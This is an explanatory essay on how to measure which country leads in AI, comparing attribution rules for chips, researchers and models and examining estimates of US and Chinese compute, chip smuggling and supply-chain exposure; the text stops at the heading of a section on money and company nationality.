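# How to measure which country leads in AI when talent, capital and model weights cross borders

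## What it means for a country to lead, and how things are assigned to countries

Comparisons of countries' strength in artificial intelligence (AI) draw on many kinds of data: test scores of AI models, stocks of specialised chips, investment, scientific papers, surveys of use, and records of where researchers live and studied. Most compare the United States with China, and they often disagree. In April 2026, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) reported in its yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), that the performance gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed". About two weeks later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government institute that tests AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most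 capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated.

Both findings can be correct because they measure different things. The Stanford group compared scores on a public leaderboard at one date, which gives a gap in points. CAISI used a different set of tests to estimate how many months ago US models had reached the Chinese model's level. Neither result shows which country leads in AI more broadly.

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. Training and running models takes computing capacity, or compute, most of which comes from specialised AI chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed at 8-bit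 arithmetic divided by that of one H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia. Export controls are government limits on selling or sending listed goods and technology abroad. The ones that matter most here are US limits on advanced AI chips for China.

### What "leading" can mean

Most headlines about an AI race are about who has the best model. That depends on a single product on a single date, and one company can put a whole country in first place.

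A country that leads in inputs has the most capacity, in the form of chips, electricity, money and researchers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from a research group that tracks the field, estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The size of a lead in inputs depends a good deal on the unit. In the figures that Haag (2025) compiled for the US Federal Reserve in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, the United States has 5,381 data centres to China's 449, a ratio of twelve to one, but 33.4 million installed servers to China's 21.2 million, a ratio of only about 1.6 to one.

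A country can also lead in using AI, if more of its people, firms and machines run it, regardless of who built it. Fortune (2026), citing the same Stanford survey, reported that China leads in the rollout of industrial robots, which is a partial sign of use, and also in patents and publications.

A country can also lead by being able to deny others access to AI, for example by stopping chip shipments or closing cloud accounts, even if it uses little AI itself. Leading can also mean being able to carry on when cut off. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. It calculated this by tracing chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others. A country could have an excellent model this year and still score badly on that measure, because it will need new chips for next year's model.

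Which of these matters most depends on what a country is trying to do. Brookings compared American and Chinese strategies and argued that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task). But China, it argued, is pursuing a different approach.

Every measure should also be classified by whether it counts inputs to AI development or outputs from it, because the amount of input does not closely predict the amount of output. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing resources stood idle. If the reports were right, a count of the chips would have badly overstated the work they were doing. Some things are both inputs and outputs, such as an open-weight model, which is an output of the lab that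 trained it and an input for every company that builds on it.

A stock is what exists at a moment, and a flow is what arrives or leaves over a period. In electricity, China leads on both. Haag puts China's generating capacity at roughly 3,200 gigawatts, compared with 1,293 for the United States. China added 429 gigawatts in 2024 alone, over fifteen times the US net addition. But one country can lead in stock while another leads in flow. Suppose country X has 700,000 AI chips and adds 100,000 a year, while country Y has 100,000 and adds 200,000 a year. X has seven times Y's stock but half its flow. In thousands of chips, 700 + 100*t* = 100 + 200*t* when *t* = 6, so Y catches up after six years. Both figures are accurate, but readers given only the stock would get the opposite impression of who leads from readers given only the flow.

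### Four rules for assigning things to countries

Quantifying any of these claims requires an attribution rule, which assigns a chip, company, person, paper or model to a country. Most measures use one or more of four such rules.

- The location rule assigns a thing to the country where it physically is.
- The ownership rule assigns it to the country where its owner, or the owner's parent company, has its headquarters.
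- The origin rule assigns a person to the country where they grew up or took their first degree, and a model to the country where its developer first trained it.
- The use rule assigns a thing to the country of whoever uses it, wherever it is and whoever owns it.

Location corresponds to the territorial principle in international law, under which a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens within its borders. Ownership corresponds to the nationality principle, under which a state may claim jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measures how far location and ownership diverge for data centres. It catalogues 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States and records each operator's nationality. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of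 the total investment value, which the paper uses as a rough proxy for compute. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which made up 5% of the value.

None of this capacity is American by location, but about half is American by the nationality of the operator. That share is uncertain. Richardson and colleagues could find no operator for projects accounting for 36% of the total, and excluding them raises the US share to about three quarters. Chinese projects are probably undercounted, because public information on them is scarce. Operating a data centre is also slightly different from owning it. The researchers warn against treating a legal claim as control, because several governments may claim the same building, and which one prevails depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

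*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, assesses a country's compute by how much of it is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supplied the chips. A data centre in France might belong to a French firm but use US chips, which leaves it exposed to US decisions about future deliveries. Most countries fail even the territorial test, which is the easiest to pass. The study found AI chips in 132 of the 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres) it counted, spread over just 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

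Applying the use rule also requires assigning the user to a country. If a London subsidiary of a US company rents a chip, the user is British by location and American by ownership. A measure of use therefore always depends on one of the other rules, and its makers do not always state which.

### Full and fractional counting

Even with a rule in hand, a thing may belong to several countries at once. Take a paper with three authors, two working in China and one in the United States. Full counting gives every country involved a whole unit of credit, so China gets 1 and the United States gets 1. Fractional counting divides a single unit, usually in proportion to the authors, so China gets 2/3 and the United States 1/3. (Some versions divide equally among countries, which would give each 1/2.)

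For a hundred such papers, full counting ties the two countries at 100 credits each, while fractional counting by author gives China a two-to-one lead. Full counting also assigns 200 credits for 100 papers, so national shares computed from it can sum to more than 100%. Full counting measures how many papers a country contributed to, while fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work it did. A country whose researchers collaborate widely abroad will look better under full counting.

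The counting method is a separate choice from the rule that assigns authors to countries. The counts above place authors by where they work. If the author in the United States took a first degree in China, the origin rule assigns the entire paper to China under any counting method.

### An invented laboratory

A hypothetical lab has its only office in London, and its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. The lab employs 100 researchers, all living in London; 60 took their first degree in China and 40 in India. It rents 10,000 chips located in Malaysia from a US cloud company. It trains one model on those chips and releases the weights, and everyone who downloads and runs the model is in Brazil.

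| | Location | Ownership | Origin | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | UK | US | – | – |
| 100 researchers | UK | US (employer's parent) | China 60, India 40 | – |
| 10,000 chips | Malaysia | US | – | UK |
| 1 open-weight model | UK and Brazil (copies) | US | Malaysia or UK | Brazil |

The United States has everything in the table if items are assigned by ownership, but nothing if they are assigned by location. China and India appear only under origin, and Brazil appears only because it holds and runs copies of the model. The model's origin is unclear even under the origin rule, because the training took place in Malaysia but was directed by people in London. Analysts usually assign a model to the country of its team or company, but the definition does not require this.

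Using different rules for different countries can also count the same people twice. If the American total goes by ownership and the British total by location, 100 researchers who work in Britain for an American-owned company are included in both, and the combined total counts them as 200.

Different events also change the tallies. If the parent sells the lab to a Japanese company, the lab, its researchers and its model all become Japanese under the ownership rule, even though no people or chips move. If half the researchers return home to Beijing and Bangalore and work remotely for the same employer, the location tally changes but the ownership tally does not.

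No single column shows who could deny access to whom, either. Washington could order the US cloud company to stop renting out the chips, and Malaysia's government could act against the data centre in the country. Neither government could recall the copies already in Brazil, but the Brazilian users would have no right to the next version.

### The older form of the question

Economists faced this problem long before AI. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services produced within a country's borders, whoever produces them. Gross national product (GNP) is the value of what the country's residents produce, at home or abroad. GDP follows the location rule, and GNP is close to the ownership rule. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis featured GNP from 1934 until November 1991, when it switched to GDP. *The Changeover from GNP to GDP* (Ramey, 2021) gives mostly practical reasons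 for the switch: many other countries already used GDP, it matched the coverage of employment and productivity statistics, and some of the income data behind GNP were troublesome. The bureau kept GNP for analyses of where income comes from and how people use it.

Assigning assets to countries by location works well for factories but much less well for intangible assets. In 2015 Ireland's GDP grew by 26% after inflation, and by 32% at current prices, from €193.2 billion to €255.8 billion. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, attributed the increase to the activities of a very small number of companies. Khder and colleagues found no similar rise in employment or new physical capital; multinationals had moved existing intangible assets, such as intellectual property, to Ireland. International accounting rules assign such an asset to its economic owner, the entity that takes the risks and gains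 the rewards. The OECD (2016) judged that decision-making and control appeared to have moved too, so Ireland was right to book the output. Counting residents' income instead would have reduced the jump but not removed it, since the CSO's figures show gross national income, the modern successor to GNP, rising by about 24% at current prices that year. A model's weights are also an intangible asset, and a company could transfer them between subsidiaries in an afternoon.

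Robert Reich, a professor of public policy, treated the accounting question as a political one in "Who Is Us?", a 1990 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. He compared two imaginary companies. Corporation A is American-owned and headquartered in the United States, but it employs mostly foreigners and does much of its research and complex manufacturing abroad. Corporation B is foreign-owned and headquartered abroad, but it does much of its research and complex manufacturing in the United States. Reich thought B mattered more to the country's future, because a nation's strength lies in the skills of the people who live there.

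The economist Laura Tyson, later President Clinton's chief economic adviser, replied in January 1991 with "They Are Not Us" in The American Prospect. She accepted the distinction but disputed the facts, arguing that Corporation A was rare and Corporation B hardly existed. In 1988 the domestic operations of US multinationals still accounted for 78% of their assets and 74% of their employment, and US companies did only 8.6% of their research and development abroad.

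Replying in The American Prospect (1991), Reich called those figures tautological because a firm counts as a US multinational only if most of it is in the United States. That objection seems weak, since a firm normally counts as American because its parent is, and nothing in that definition fixes the share at 78%. His argument about trade was stronger. The US trade deficit became a surplus when the foreign sales of American-owned firms were included and set against what Americans bought from foreign-owned firms, so the choice of attribution rule determined whether the US had a deficit or a surplus.

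Tyson's other argument would hold even if Reich were right about where companies put their jobs. Six Japanese companies then dominated the world supply of DRAM, the memory chips that computers depend on, and Tyson cited evidence that they had used their control of supply against foreign customers when chips were scarce in 1987 and 1988. A Texas Instruments plant in Japan might therefore do more for competition than a Fujitsu plant in the United States. Leadership in this sense is the power to deny supply to others, and it depends more on who owns a plant than on where the plant is. Tyson accepted, however, that for defence, control over production sometimes matters more than ownership.

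Both writers discussed a European rule that shows how attribution can change what it measures. For its anti-dumping policy, the European Community defined a chip's origin as the country where diffusion, a step in fabrication, takes place, regardless of who owned the plant. Japanese and American firms responded by deciding to build or expand chip factories in Europe.

Much of the disagreement arises because people want different things from leadership. Buckley (2025), in *"Who Is Us?" Revisited*, argues that the policies that most benefit people within a country's territory differ markedly from those that most benefit the assets it owns around the world. On Reich's view, the invented lab is largely a British strength because its people work and pass on what they know in London. Tyson would look at who decides where the next hundred researchers go, and the parent company in the United States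 makes that decision.

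## Counting chips: who owns them, where they are and who uses them

No public register records how many AI chips exist, where they are or who owns them. Analysts estimate the totals from what chip companies earn, then estimate each buyer's or country's share. For China, the largest component of the estimate is also the most uncertain.

### How analysts build a chip count

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI, which in 2026 began publishing linked datasets of the AI chips sold, owned, imported and used. The sales data underlie much of the rest. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists their sources as earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports. The simplest calculation divides a vendor's revenue from a chip by the chip's price. For example, a vendor that earned a hypothetical $10 billion from a chip priced at $25,000 delivered 400,000 of them.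 Public accounts are seldom that detailed, so outside analysts' estimates fill the gaps. The data cover the major chip designers (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*), so many small ones are left out.

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by dividing each vendor's chips among buyers, using the vendors' comments about their customers, analysts' estimates and reports of large purchases. Nearly every input is uncertain, so it runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input from a plausible range and calculates the result. The headline figure is the median result, and the published range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when their order is fairly secure, because both depend on the same uncertain total of Nvidia chips.

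Vendors record revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre, so a count of chips owned at the end of 2025 includes some that were not yet running. Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely. It attributes a cluster to the technology company behind it even when outside investors hold a stake, and attributes rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out.

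### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The last step is to convert all the chips to H100-equivalents (H100e), using their peak 8-bit speeds. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

H100e works less well as a unit for inference, which means running a finished model for its users, because inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory and H100e doesn't account for memory. For example, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed sharply but gave it unusually fast memory. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates that China bought about 1,495,000 H20s before sales stopped in April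 2025. These count as only 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each, even though Zakaria considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference.

If each H20 counted as one H100, China's legal purchases of foreign chips would rise from about 460,000 H100e to 1.73 million. That overstates the correction, because a fair unit for inference would also change the ratings of everyone else's chips, including the newer ones that US companies own. Still, the choice of unit alone can cut the figure by nearly three-quarters.

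Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of its hardware research, includes an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Using that index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks) grew almost twice as much in a year as its 8-bit compute, which grew 2.6-fold. Comparing countries on this index could give quite different results from comparing them in H100 equivalents.

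Counting chips without converting them to compute overstates the share of countries that rely on slower chips. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute because it relies more on slower chips, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's import data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The conversion uses manufacturers' rated speeds, which is a particular problem for Huawei, now China's largest source of AI compute, because outsiders have few tests showing how close its chips and software come to their ratings.

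### Three datasets, three rules

Epoch AI's owners, imports and users datasets apply the ownership, location and use rules respectively.

| | Owners | Imports | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ownership | Location | Use |
| United States | 71% (five companies only) | 72% | About 6.1 million H100e (five labs only) |
| China | Just over 5% | About 10% | No figure |
| Period | Stock at the end of 2025 | Deliveries since 2022 | December 2025 |
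| Main evidence | Vendor revenue, reports of purchases | Customs records, Chinese production | Power capacity, company filings |

Five hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, own 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% at the start of 2024, Epoch AI estimates. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone owns the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, mostly in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies together own less than any one of the top US hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

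The US share of chips is almost the same by ownership (71%) and by location (72%), but this is largely a coincidence. The ownership figure includes chips that the five companies keep abroad, in countries such as Ireland and Malaysia, but excludes those belonging to other US owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave. The location figure includes every chip in the US, whoever owns it. The true US share by ownership must be higher than 71%, but Epoch AI's data do not show by how much, because much of the remainder is in a category called "Other".

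The imports dataset uses customs records to trace where advanced AI chips go after packaging, which is possible because nearly all of them are packaged in Taiwan. It covers several years of deliveries, and the recent ones are more lopsided than the total. According to the dataset, the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

Another way to apply the location rule is to count the biggest sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction by July 2026, with a capacity of about 12 million H100e. Only three of the top 60 were in China. However, those sites represented only about 27% of the world's deployed compute, and counting only the biggest sites understates the position of a country that spreads its chips over many smaller buildings. Information about China is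 also less complete. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data on AI clusters, called the Chinese numbers lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned expansion because they knew too little about its projects.

The users dataset, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, covers five US developers. Its estimates for December 2025 are:

| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
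|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies do not disclose how they split chips between the AI labs, outside customers and products such as advertising. The figure for OpenAI is easier to estimate because the company has published its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

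OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The ownership rule therefore assigns very few chips to two of the world's leading developers. The use rule assigns them about 2.9 million H100e between them, roughly equal to the highest of the estimates for China below that use only medians. The choice of rule has little effect on the US total, because the companies that own the chips are American too, but it matters a great deal for a country whose companies rent abroad.

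A chip's user can mean the lab that runs models on it or the person who types the question. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion people worldwide. If the person counts as the user, much of that second half belongs to other countries, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to the lab.

### China's total

Zakaria's estimate for ChinaTalk adds up four channels through which Chinese companies get compute. Each has its own evidence and its own range.

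| Channel | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate of legal purchases is the most reliable of these, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The total covers several generations of chips, including the H20s and about 116,000 H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The H800s add more than half as much computing power to the total as the H20s, although there were fewer than a tenth as many. The total leaves out pending orders for Nvidia's H200, which could raise it a good deal.

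Huawei accounts for about 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e made by Chinese companies. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms supply the other 203,000 or so. The range comes mainly from uncertainty about how to convert Huawei's chips into H100e, and partly from uncertainty about how many chips were made.

The remote-access figure is the largest and has the weakest evidence behind it. Zakaria estimated the size of known projects, above all a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle, and added ranges for other data centres in Asia, Europe and the United States. He then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered arrangements. None of the four major US cloud providers would tell him what share of their compute serves Chinese companies.

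Zakaria also doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader of the article objected that the delay should not prevent training and that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably the bigger barrier. The reader's view seems more plausible, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the distance to the engineers matters far less.

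Adding the channels one at a time, against a world total of about 20 million H100e, shows where the different figures for China come from:

| What the count includes | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Adding smaller Chinese chipmakers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Adding remote access | 2.84 million | 14% |

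The first row has about the same coverage as Epoch AI's owners dataset, which puts China's share at just over 5%. The third row estimates all the chips physically in China and is close to the 10% in the imports dataset. The last row follows the use rule. Changing the counting rule alone nearly triples China's share, from about 5% to 9% to 14%.

The attribution rule explains only part of the difference between 5% and 14%. Most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China, so complete counts by ownership and by location should give similar answers. The step from 5% to 9% comes mostly from coverage, because Epoch AI's owners dataset omits smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese makers. Only the step from 9% to 14% comes from changing the rule.

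If a Chinese company rents chips from a US cloud company, counting consistently by use means adding them to China's total and subtracting them from America's. Comparing China's 14% by use with America's 71% by ownership therefore counts some chips twice. If US companies owned all the chips in Zakaria's remote-access figure, the correction would lower their share by about five percentage points.

Mismatched dates can distort a country's share just as much. Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100e by July 2026, more than twice the 20 million that analysts use for the end of 2025. Dividing China's 2.8 million by the later total would give 6%, which a reader could mistake for a collapse in China's position.

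The overall range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world's compute, is probably too wide for the 90% confidence that Zakaria attaches to it. Its limits roughly match the sums of the four estimates' low ends (1.75 million) and high ends (4.8 million). The total would reach either figure only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. That could happen if the errors share a cause, but if they are independent, the range should be narrower.

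A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which another reader cited in a comment on ChinaTalk's article, put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, but a chip's speed depends on how precise each calculation is, and the quoted figure doesn't specify the precision. An H100 can do about two petaflops at 8-bit precision and about one at 16-bit, so the official total is equivalent to about 0.8 million H100e if measured at 8-bit and 1.6 million if measured at 16-bit. The 16-bit total is not far from Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but the match means little while the precision is unknown.

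### Estimating from the work the chips do

In the other half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino started from demand. He estimated how much computing China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generators and surveillance systems need, and then how many chips that would require. He and Zakaria did not compare figures until both had finished.

Corvino's calculation has four steps.

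1. Inference needs about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers are the largest category, at about 50,000. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000.
2. Chips that serve users are idle some of the time. If they are busy 55% of the time, China needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. This builds on the training time that the Chinese lab DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, which Corvino raised by half because he suspects underreporting. With clusters active four months a year at 80% utilisation, it requires another 128,000 H100e, for a total of about 558,000.
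4. Many of the chips China has bought are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Corvino assumes that 20% of the whole fleet is working at a given moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.2 is 2.8 million.

The estimate nearly matches Zakaria's, which both writers found encouraging. But the last step divides by 20%, multiplying the earlier result by five, and the 20% comes from conversations and a range that others commonly suggest. Using 10% instead gives a total of 5.6 million, and using 30% gives 1.9 million.

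That step also seems to contain a mistake, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests and between training runs. If 20% is the share of all chips working at any moment, Corvino should have divided the number at work, which is 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training. That gives 271,000 ÷ 0.2, or about 1.4 million. The original figure could still be right if 20% is the share of chips that China has put into service at all, but ChinaTalk defines it by activity, and so low a share in service would need separate evidence. The agreement between the two estimates therefore only weakly supports 2.8 million. Still, the demand estimate makes it hard to believe that China has far less than a million H100e, unless Corvino has greatly overestimated the computing work.

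### How many chips were smuggled

Smuggled chips count as Chinese under all the rules once they are in China and in Chinese hands, but nobody records them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had entered China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute, not counting what its companies rent abroad, and the top of the range would be more than half.

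Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first started from indictments and press investigations, where the alleged quantities add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch reduced this figure because some allegations might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. Its median guess was that authorities and journalists had found a quarter of the total, but it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, a range that can change the result by a factor of eight. This method gave a median of 530,000 H100e. For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers that reporters found in China by estimates of how much each one sold. This gave 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range.

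The figure is higher than ChinaTalk's count of 452,000, and much of the difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated 280,000 smuggled chips and ChinaTalk 216,000, a gap of 30%. The gap is 54% in H100e because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because both draw on an earlier study by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. New evidence can also change the estimates quickly. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro in March 2026, because the defendants' alleged sales raised the minimum that his simulation would allow.

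Trade statistics offer a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, since customs figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons.

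Customs offices use different rules to attribute trade to countries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China's customs office records the country where a product was made, while Taiwan's records the country it ships to. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China records an import from Taiwan and Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. That accounts for the mismatch without any crime, and the category includes ordinary servers that can be sold to China legally. SemiAnalysis bases its case for smuggling on the servers' average cost of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which it regards as possible only for AI servers.

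Nanos and colleagues conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, that would be about 1.4 million H100e, near the top of Epoch AI's range. The comparison is rough because the SemiAnalysis figure is from December 2026, nearly a year after Epoch AI's cut-off, and smuggling may have continued in between.

### Megaspeed

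Chips owned by the cloud company Megaspeed are hard to assign to a country under any rule. Megaspeed is registered in Singapore. It bought US-designed chips, put them in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). That number of chips is more than three times Grunewald's estimate of how many H200s entered mainland China after the US government allowed their sale in December 2025.

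| Rule | Country of the 136,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Singapore on paper; China if Chinese interests control the company |
| Location | Malaysia and its neighbours; China for any chips that went there |
| Use | China |
| Nationality of the chip designer | United States |

The ownership row depends on how far one looks behind the registration. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as security. When reporters from the New York Times visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were in China. To Grunewald, these ties make Megaspeed look much like a Chinese company, and the chips much like Alibaba's property. This affects more than statistics. Renting such chips to Chinese customers was generally legal as long as neither the owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, so the law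 itself used an ownership rule. (The Commerce Department issued a new rule on November 19, 2026, which a later section takes up with the wider debate about remote access.)

The location of the chips is disputed. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. US officials suspect some of the chips went to China, but Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it counted every one. Huang also told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

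Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations counts the missing 50,000 chips as about 111,000 H100e, well over a third of the list's total. If Nvidia's later count is right, those chips should come off the list, and the smuggling estimate that Epoch AI scales up from it should fall. The estimate would shrink by a smaller share than the list, because the model already allowed for the possibility that none of the chips had reached China.

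Epoch AI's owners dataset counts a Singaporean cloud company's chips under "Other", outside both the American and the Chinese totals. If chips are counted by who uses them, the same chips are Chinese whether they are in Malaysia or in Shenzhen. An analyst who adds smuggled chips to rented ones has to count the disputed 50,000 as one or the other, and could easily count them twice.

Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents indicate Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, the servers count as Chinese whether they are counted by owner, location or user, but a dataset built from official sales to Chinese customers would still miss them.

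### Countries that host AI without owning it

Malaysia has a great deal of compute when chips are counted by location, but very little when they are counted by owner or user. Many countries are in a similar position. The Oxford study of compute sovereignty found AI chips in 132 cloud regions across 33 countries. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries both hosted AI chips and had domestic companies running the data centres, ITPro reports. In South America only Brazil hosted any public cloud regions with AI chips, and in Africa only South Africa. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to running models, not training them.

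The study covered three American, three Chinese and three European providers. It therefore missed smaller local companies, which may supply a fair amount of compute in their home markets, and the private data centres that companies build for their own use. It also counted regions without regard to size, finding 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. By that measure the three are about equal, but Epoch AI's import data put American compute at seven times China's. A count of regions shows which countries have any AI computing, but it is a poor guide to how much they have.

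*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) extends the distinction between hosting and owning to the rest of the industry. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from raw materials to finished models, and records whether a country's companies are active in each one and whether the activity takes place on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are active in nine elements, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam's companies are active in one element, while its territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link proves that a government has control.

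A host government has some power over the data centres on its territory because it can tax, inspect or close them, but it cannot easily replace the chips when they are out of date. A country that owns data centres abroad can decide where the next chips go, but it relies on the host government to keep the existing ones running.

### Who makes the chips

Neither of the two leading countries makes most of the advanced chips counted in its total. Nvidia supplied most of the chips in the Oxford study, and factories in Taiwan made the vast majority of them. The old European Community rule assigned a chip to the country where a certain step of fabrication took place. Under that rule, nearly all of the world's AI compute would count as Taiwanese.

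The United States and China both depend on Taiwan, but China appears to be more vulnerable. Epoch AI modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the US and Chinese economies, and found that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. This ratio doesn't show how large either country's losses would be. It also concerns future supply. Chips already in data centres would keep working after a blockade, so the existing stock would matter more in the first months of a crisis.

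China's best protection would be its own chip industry, which is growing but still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimated 904,000 H100e from Chinese chipmakers is a large part of China's total but small compared with Nvidia's output. Some of it also depends on foreign parts, so even a chip with a Chinese designer and owner can need a foreign supplier.

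The United States is vulnerable too, because its chip industry relies on China. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that semiconductor production requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). The 5% figure may understate this dependence because it measures spending, and chipmakers may spend very little on a material that would stop production if it ran out.

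## Money and the nationality of companies

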